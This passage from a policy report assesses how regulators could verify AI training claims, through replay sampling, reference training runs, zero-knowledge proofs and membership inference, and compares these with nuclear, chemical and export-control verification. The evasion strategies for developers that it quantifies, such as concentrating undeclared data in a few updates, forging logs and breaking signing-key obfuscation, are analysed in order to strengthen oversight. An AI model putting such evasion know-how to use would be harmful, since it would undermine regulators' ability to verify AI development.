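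However, the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which is the easiest pattern to catch. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a developer could put 150 million undeclared tokens into ten updates. Replaying 1% of updates would miss all ten 90% of the time. At that replay rate, the chance of detection reaches 95% when the developer tampers with about 300 updates, or 4.5 billion tokens.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the test results. Training on different data normally changes so many weights that a replay detects the change from the sketch. But if an attacker found a change to 1,000 of 2 billion weights that left the sketch unaltered, a replay would catch it only if the one weight it compares at random were among those 1,000. The chance of that is 0.01 × 1,000 / (2 × 10^9), or 5 in a billion. Liu and Sharma tried to find such changes in a 100-million-parameter model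 and could not alter its answers much without damaging its ordinary performance. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack by the system's designers.

Liu and Sharma's most doubtful assumption is that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the software that signs the record. This software runs on the developer's own machines, and only code obfuscation protects its keys. The assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, but a state could give a team of specialists months to break the obfuscation. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead, but they chose obfuscation for speed.

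The verifier must also have the starting weights, and the training program must be too small to hide data in. Each run must be limited to one attempt, with an abandoned run counting as a failure, because otherwise a developer could restart until the random replays missed its cheating.

### Training a second model for comparison

In SciCheck (November 2026), the verifier trains a reference model under the same published plan as the developer. A statistical test then compares the two runs using measurements such as the size and direction of each update. The verifier also replays ten randomly chosen segments of the developer's run, each 50 updates long.

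Nguyen and colleagues tested this on image and physics models with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The full system rejected every run in which they had corrupted the training data, and wrongly rejected 0–4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. It was less reliable at catching runs in which the developer had skipped part of the training and invented the records for it. It accepted 31–47% of these runs when 10% of the training was invented, and 2–4% when 30% was.

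Only the replays caught invented training. The statistical test did not help, because a forger can copy realistic measurements from genuine training. To catch 95% of runs that are 10% invented, the verifier would have to replay 29 segments instead of ten.

The verifier set a loose tolerance for one model because its calculations were so hard to repeat exactly. As a result, a replayed segment containing 35 genuine updates and 15 invented ones passed. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to survive replay. Their protocol also doesn't yet check that the segments join up and lead to the submitted model, so a developer could present the records of one run and the weights of another.

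Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. For the 42-day example, verification would occupy the same cluster for 63 to 97 days. SciCheck is useful for small scientific models, but replays alone would be a better starting point for large ones.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Verifiers could get near-certainty by using a zero-knowledge proof instead of sampling. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data. A proof covering the whole run, from the starting weights to the released checkpoint, would rule out undeclared data in that run.

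The difficulty is the amount of computation required. *zkDL* (2023) presents its system as the first of this kind for deep learning, and it handled networks with about 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) have since collected times for several other systems. The times below come from different hardware and security settings, so they show only rough scale.

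| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | A complete training run | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training update | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning update | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score on an auditor's text | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
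| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

VeriLoRA handles much larger models than Kaizen because it proves a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Even so, Xia and colleagues say that proving an update takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At four minutes of proving per update, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 updates would take 28 days to prove on one GPU. If the same ratio applied to the 42-day run in the example, proving it on the same cluster would take about 115 years.

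zkLLMPoT is faster because it doesn't prove the training at all. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This stops the developer from tuning the model to the test, but it says nothing about which data produced the weights. The times are also totals from separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial inputs, rather than from complete proofs.

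*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs usually disclose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Trusted execution environments are much faster and could keep the procedure private, but the verifier has to trust the chipmaker.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a blueprint in June 2026 that would combine proofs with sampling. The developer would commit to its dataset, starting weights and a private description of the training procedure before the run, and to intermediate results during it. Network taps would provide independent evidence of the traffic between servers. An auditor would pick training steps at random, then pick random values within those steps, and the developer would have to prove only that those values were correct. If 1% of the entries in a table of results were wrong, checking 4,605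 random entries would almost certainly reveal an error.

The blueprint also covers claims about what the data contains. A developer might promise that a public classifier would flag less than 2% of its documents as dangerous. The auditor would draw random documents from the Merkle tree, and the developer would prove the classifier's result for each without revealing the text. By a standard bound, about 18,400 documents are enough to estimate the flagged share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is. A sample of that size would be suitable for checking a 2% limit, but it could not reliably detect a few hundred banned documents among a billion.

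Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the design, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several datacentres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The team thinks the greatest risk is in proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight, and says a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol.

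### Membership inference

Without training records, a verifier can only look for signs of the data in the finished model. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. An unusually good prediction suggests the model has memorised the text.

For large models, membership inference is weak evidence of what was in the training data. A model can predict a familiar legal notice well without having trained on that particular copy, and it may have learned a novel's famous lines from reviews. A text that appears only once among 15 trillion tokens may also leave almost no trace. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that membership inference cannot reliably confirm or refute the use of a specific record, particularly in large models.

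The signal is also faint. The ancestry test by Kuditipudi and colleagues overcame this by combining a very large number of passages, but a rightsholder with one article can't do that.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a test flags 5% of the documents a developer used and 1% of those the developer did not use. If the developer used 10,000 of a million candidate documents, the test would flag 500 of them, along with 9,900 that the developer never used. Investigators usually can't measure the false-alarm rate, because that requires similar documents that they know the developer did not use.

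A publisher can get around this by generating 1,000 random strings, choosing one at random and including only that one in its articles before publishing them. If a model later predicts the published string better than the other 999, that is good evidence that the developer used the articles or copies of them, because it would happen by chance only 1 time in 1,000. If the model doesn't, the developer may still have used the articles, because a filter may have removed only the string.

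### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The AI Office's template covers the main sources of data and the most heavily scraped websites, rather than individual documents. The summary can help a newspaper find out that a developer scraped its site, but it is unverified, since the provider writes it from its own records and does not have to publish a commitment to the dataset.

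The EU's new powers to demand information could give officials more records, but both the summary and the files they would check it against come from the provider. Even a summary that listed every source would not show that a particular document was absent.

A small change to the rule would make later checks possible. Providers could file the root of a Merkle tree of their training data before training and add a root for each new set of data. They would not have to reveal any documents, and an investigator who later had grounds to ask for the data could confirm that the provider had not changed it since filing the root.

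### Conditions for including data pipelines in a regime

Regulators can already require developers to commit to their datasets, filters and environments. Before accepting a claim that training used a particular document, they should ask for the document's Merkle proof and replay the update that the developer says used it. A cooperative company could do this today for a small model. For a frontier model, the verifier would need a trusted cluster large enough to replay the update, and the developer would have to save the weights and optimizer state from shortly before it.

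A claim that training did not use some data should specify what counts as a match, such as any identical passage of 50 tokens. The verifier should search the committed text itself, in a secure environment on the developer's premises, so that it can also look for translations and paraphrases. Until the regime can detect undeclared data, the certificate should state only that the verifier found no match in the declared data. Membership inference can help investigators decide where to look, but a regulator should not clear or penalise a company on that evidence alone.

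No method is ready yet to show that a frontier developer trained a model only on declared data. Training Witnesses is the most promising starting point because its overhead is modest, but an independent team should first attack it on a much larger model, including by concentrating undeclared data in a few updates. The signing key should be in hardware that the developer doesn't control. The records must run without gaps from the starting weights to the registered checkpoint, and compute accounting must rule out further training elsewhere. Reinforcement learning needs its own trial, in which the verifier also replays some of the model's attempts and their scoring.

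The drafters should then decide how much undeclared data would matter and set the replay rate accordingly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad updates, the verifier would have to replay about 26% of the run. If that costs too much, the drafters should rely on testing the finished model for the dangerous knowledge instead of promising that the data never went in.

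## How treaties and laws have added new things to verify

Drafters in other fields have also had to choose between a rule limited to what inspectors can check and a broader rule that may need verification methods developed later. Nuclear testing is an especially well-documented case because governments argued for four decades over which explosions a treaty should cover.

### The 1963 treaty and underground tests

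Test-ban talks began in 1955. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed on a monitoring system with 170–180 posts on land and ten on ships. Tests in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect, but well-contained underground tests gave off only seismic waves, which monitors could confuse with those of earthquakes. The United States and Britain therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. As better data reduced the estimated number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests, the two countries lowered their demand from 12–20 inspections a year to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

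In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. The U.S. Department of State's history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, records that the negotiators then finished within ten days. They banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where both sides thought their existing monitoring was good enough, and they created no inspectorate. They also banned peaceful nuclear explosions in these environments, which made the treaty easier to verify because nobody could reliably tell such explosions from weapon tests without extra controls.

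The science was uncertain enough for each government to find support for its own position. When the experts met in 1958, they had seismic records from only one underground nuclear test. By 1959 they had several more, and Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how the two delegations fitted different formulas to them. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y the explosive yield in kilotons, the formulas were

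United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as such a test, while the Soviets eventually settled on 3,000. Scientists split by country over the American seismograph, with no Soviet defending it and no American criticising it. But the American physicists Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, agreed on the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion up to 300-fold.

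Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. They doubt that the US Senate would have approved a full ban in 1963, however many inspections it allowed. The limits of seismology were an obstacle that year, but they cannot explain why full negotiations on a comprehensive ban did not resume until 1994. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the meantime.

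### The threshold treaty's sixteen-year wait

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and in Moscow President Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, and the US most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with its weapons programme.

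The later dispute was about measuring yields near the limit. The US formula for converting magnitude into yield came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan travel better, so an explosion there looks larger than the same explosion in Nevada. An 80-kiloton US test in Alaska in 1965 had already shown the problem, because the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that readings from Soviet tests needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. The smaller correction made the US less likely to miss a violation but more likely to mistake a legal test for one. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

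Officials also misinterpreted the error margin. They said seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600, so a cheater could not count on the error being in its favour.

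Better measurement was possible. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, combining them gives a factor of

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. The treaty also called for the two countries to exchange the yields of past tests, which would have shown how to correct for the local rock. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates. The exchange took place in 1988.

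That year each country also let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. In this Joint Verification Experiment, the US used its preferred method, CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings at the Nevada test at 155–163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while the Soviet news agency said distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's claimed error of 30%. CORRTEX works only if the verifier knows about a test in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests.

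The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible, and the experiment's participants valued the personal trust it created at least as much as the measurements. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Its verification protocol included both seismic monitoring and measurement of the shock wave, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

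Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on politics. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban, while the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits and used doubts about verification to postpone them. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union and sued the US government for test data, so this is partly a participant's account. But a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment supports the technical argument, finding that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

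### A sensor network ahead of its treaty

Scientists from more than 50 countries had worked on monitoring procedures for a comprehensive nuclear test ban since 1976, and Ringdal (1996) records that a trial seismic network began full-scale operation in January 1995, the year before the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty calls for a working network when it enters into force, but *Article IV*, a US analysis of its verification terms, notes that it does not specify how small an explosion the network must detect.

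The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 (Congressional Research Service, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*), and nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have yet to ratify. But the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), said in February 2026 that 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring network were operating. They could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, one three-hundredth of the 1974 limit.

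That month the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denied (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for the CTBTO to determine their cause. The treaty allows on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it enters into force.

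### Iraq and undeclared nuclear sites

The IAEA verifies that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until 1991 it concentrated on the material and sites they had declared. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors uncovered a large weapons programme in Iraq that annual IAEA inspections had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* points out that some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting.

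Technology and law only partly explain this failure. The IAEA's agreements did not restrict it to declared material, but in practice it assessed one facility at a time and did not look for undeclared activity elsewhere in the country. PNNL, a US government laboratory, explains that the IAEA could make some improvements under its existing powers, while others needed a new agreement. The existing powers allowed inspectors, for instance, to wipe surfaces at declared sites and send the dust to laboratories that could detect traces of enriched uranium.

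The new agreement was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which followed a five-year reappraisal, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. Countries that accept it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. But countries are free to decline the protocol. The IAEA reports that it was in force in 141 states by March 2023.

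### Counting missiles instead of warheads

Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons have mostly limited missiles, launchers and bombers, because these are easier to count than warheads. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could see. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles later helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. That treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles but let each side remove and keep the nuclear warheads.

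Later treaties also limited warheads, using counting rules. Under the 1991 START I treaty, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors chose a missile and counted the covered objects on it, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Neither treaty limited warheads in storage. New START expired on 5 February 2026, as StratNews Global reported.

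To verify a limit on stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. A detector could measure the radiation coming through the container, but a detailed reading would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Researchers have tried two main ways to avoid revealing them.

The first is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the reading and shows only a green or red light. It might check for weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. The owner could rig the device to show green, and the inspectors could rig it to record the reading, so both must be able to examine it and neither can be alone with it afterwards. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built and tested a prototype together.

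The second is to compare the object with a warhead that inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. In 2014 physicists proposed a way to do this without recording the secret reading. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a particular detector. The owner secretly preloads the detector with 700, so the total should be 1,000. The inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object being checked. If both totals are 1,000, the inspector learns that the two objects match but not that each added 300. A fake that added only 250 would give a total of 950. In 2016 researchers demonstrated the idea with arrangements of metal cubes.

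Neither method has become a routine part of a treaty. Both would need trials on real warheads, using equipment that each rival state had examined. Governments have had little reason to pay for such trials while they could verify treaties by counting missiles instead.

### Clauses that let the scope grow

Some regimes can change what they cover without a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and its schedules list the chemicals that countries must declare and inspectors monitor. A new nerve agent is therefore already illegal as a weapon, and member states can add it to the schedules later.

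Any member can propose an addition. If the convention's executive council recommends it and no country objects within 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice. If a country objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of members. The conference made the first additions in the treaty's history in November 2019, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The additions were based on a joint proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and a separate one from Russia. They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Laboratories had already identified the Salisbury agent, so verification could build on existing work.

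The 1963 test ban was much harder to extend. An amendment needed the approval of a majority of all members, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1988 six countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States made clear it would block any amendment, and the conference of January 1991 did not change the treaty (U.S. Department of State).

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to change the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to keep up with technological advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

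The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should weigh, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users, and the Commission can amend this list too. If it raised or lowered the threshold, the EU would still depend on the provider's estimate of training compute. The other criteria need different evidence. Officials with the weights can count parameters and rerun benchmarks, but figures for data and users come mainly from the provider. The Act lets the Commission add a criterion without showing that outsiders can check it.

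### US export controls: from chips to remote access

The United States has widened its export controls several times since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes that rule. In November 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains this requirement.

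In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models to its export controls. Most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so officials never found out how well they could police exports of a file. BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until November 2026.

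The rule that removed it added remote access to the things that need verifying. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in foreign datacentres without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a datacentre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the training speed assumed earlier, that many H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

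| Date | What BIS added | Main evidence available to officials |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips going to China | Licences, customs records and visits to buyers |
| November 2023 | Chips going to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Company ownership records |
| January 2025 | Closed model weights | Developers' own security and transfer records |
| November 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Datacentres' customer and billing records |

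Each addition made the controls harder to verify by inspecting shipments at customs. The remote-access rule covers linked datacentres together and applies if a datacentre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Yet compliance depends on what sellers and operators know. They must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for indirect ownership, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Billing records can show how much computing a customer rented, but they may not reveal that the customer was acting for someone else. The location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act would not reveal that either.

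### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the country responsible cooperates. Satellites can photograph large datacentres, but no comparable method reveals from abroad what their chips are computing. AI verifiers therefore depend more on access than test-ban monitors did.

Nuclear inspectors can also tell when plutonium is missing from a store. The IAEA's methods of accounting for material may therefore help track chips, but not checkpoints, which a thief can copy without removing anything.

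AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. A 150-kiloton explosion was the same size in 1990 as in 1974, although more accurate missiles had made large warheads less important. If computing per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, the estimate used earlier for datacentres, the same power supply would support about 1,800 times as much computing after sixteen years. Harack and colleagues also warn that better algorithms could let developers do much more with the same amount of compute. Even the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the new chemical schedules would be a long time for an AI rule to remain out of date.

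AI verifiers can use cryptography to check information without seeing it, which gives them one advantage over the physicists working on warheads. Harack and colleagues point out that the internet already relies on cryptographic verification on a global scale.

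## The argument for adding objects in stages

The 1963 test ban covered only the explosions that both sides thought they could monitor. The case for building an AI regime in a similar way has five premises:

1. Rivals will not accept limits they cannot check.
2. Verifiers can check compute sooner than anything else.
3. Training compute alone captures a shrinking share of what makes AI systems capable or dangerous.
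4. Methods for verifying other objects will mature at different rates.
5. The parties can agree beforehand on the test each method must pass.

If these premises are true, a regime should start with compute and add each of the other objects once the method for verifying that object has passed its test. The argument is broadly right, but "compute" has to mean chips and datacentres rather than a model's training compute. The regime also needs a rule for the period before a method is ready.

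### Limits that nobody can check

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "automated AI development" means using AI to build better AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that no lab could risk slowing down by itself.

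Companies do accept some limits that nobody checks, but these have been modest. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days after training each model before using it to research better ones (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for both steps from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

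Rival states have also agreed to limits they couldn't check, but it would be unwise to rely on such limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

Good verification methods would not guarantee an agreement either. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down and urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), an objection that better inspections would not resolve.

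### Which compute to start with

Claims about training compute are among the harder ones to verify because they concern a model's past. A verification regime should therefore start with hardware, which inspectors can already count if they have access.

The supply chain also favours hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes nearly all AI chips and dominates the advanced packaging they need. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

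However, someone must have the authority to demand a list of chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools and rates hardware inventories low in feasibility, because no central body can require them. It rates a public database of news reports, company announcements and shipping data high, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The second premise therefore holds for the technology, but the institutions do not yet have the authority they need.

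### What training compute leaves out

MIRI calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy for what a model can do. The most capable models still tend to be those trained with the most compute, but developers have several other ways to improve a model or reduce the compute it needs.

One is distillation. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and its developer uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the smaller model takes about 5 × 10^22. The EU's guidelines count both but leave out the training of the larger model. The counted total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do.

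Policymakers already treat distillation as a way around controls. The US think tank IFP wants several government agencies to help companies counter it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Distillation may help explain why the gap is so small, but the estimate does not show how much distillation contributes.

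Post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run, can also add abilities with little compute. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. A hundred H100s could do that much computation in about 29 days. A limit on the main training run would not cover post-training that someone else did later on downloaded weights.

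A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for the example model. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as much, while the model's training compute stays at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. After generating 45 trillion tokens, the model has used as much compute for inference as for training, but a training threshold does not include inference compute.

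Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used better memory management and synthetic data to produce a competitive model far more cheaply than its US rivals. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years to cover the same ability.

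Distributed training over slow connections lets a developer spread the work over more and smaller sites. This makes the compute figure harder to check, though it doesn't make the figure a worse measure of the model.

These examples show that training compute is an incomplete measure, but not how quickly its relative importance is declining. There is also evidence that the main training run still matters a great deal. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph showing that models' ability to predict text had improved much faster over the past year or so.

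All these techniques except better algorithms still use compute somewhere, and better algorithms need chips to run on. The weaknesses of a training threshold are therefore a reason to keep track of chips and collect a wider range of information about how they are used.

### Thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. Those four are the MIRI draft and three 2025 proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table's last column uses the H100 training speed assumed earlier.

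| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses training above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold given | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |

The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be illegal under the first two proposals and need a licence under the others.

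The threshold determines which other objects the regime has to verify. A ban at 10^27 could rely mainly on known sites, because a cluster of 290,000 H100s would be very hard to hide. A ban at 10^24 works only if verifiers know where nearly all the chips are, since a cluster of 290 could be in an ordinary building. Even three H100s running for 100 days would reach the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

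Searching for small sites also takes much more work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If better algorithms force a regime to lower its threshold, it may have to search for far more sites just as each one becomes harder to recognise. Monitoring chips at known sites avoids this problem because inspectors can check each chip whatever the threshold, although the cost rises as the threshold falls.

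Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10^19 operations per second and Aguirre at 10^20, about the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. These limits would be easier to verify than a limit on the total compute used in a training run, because inspectors can work out a cluster's maximum speed from the number and type of its chips.

### What Amodei's principles would require

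*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for US legislation. Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His principles include little about training compute, so enforcing them would require evidence about other objects.

| Principle | What a verifier would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model | No training run or internal use went undeclared |
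| Official or licensed testers examine each frontier model, and the government can block it | The tested model is the one in use, and no blocked model is running |
| Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees | The company has not kept relevant systems or records from them |
| A much more capable model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next | When training finished, and which internal jobs have used the model since |
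| Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | How capable each company's best model is, including unreleased ones |

The waiting period applies to a checkpoint, but a company could break it by running the new model on chips that auditors don't know about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this is why nearly all limits on AI research depend on a verified account of compute, even those that never mention it.

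The order in which a regime adds objects therefore matters. It can register approved checkpoints immediately, because a verifier only has to compare hashes. But to check a claim that the register lists every frontier model a company has trained, the verifier needs a complete account of the company's workloads, which requires knowing about all its chips. A method for verifying checkpoints could pass its own test and still be of little use for checking this claim.

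Amodei also wants to stop China from using foreign datacentres remotely, protect model weights better and crack down on distillation. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Enforcing a rule against distillation would require evidence of what customers did with a model's answers.

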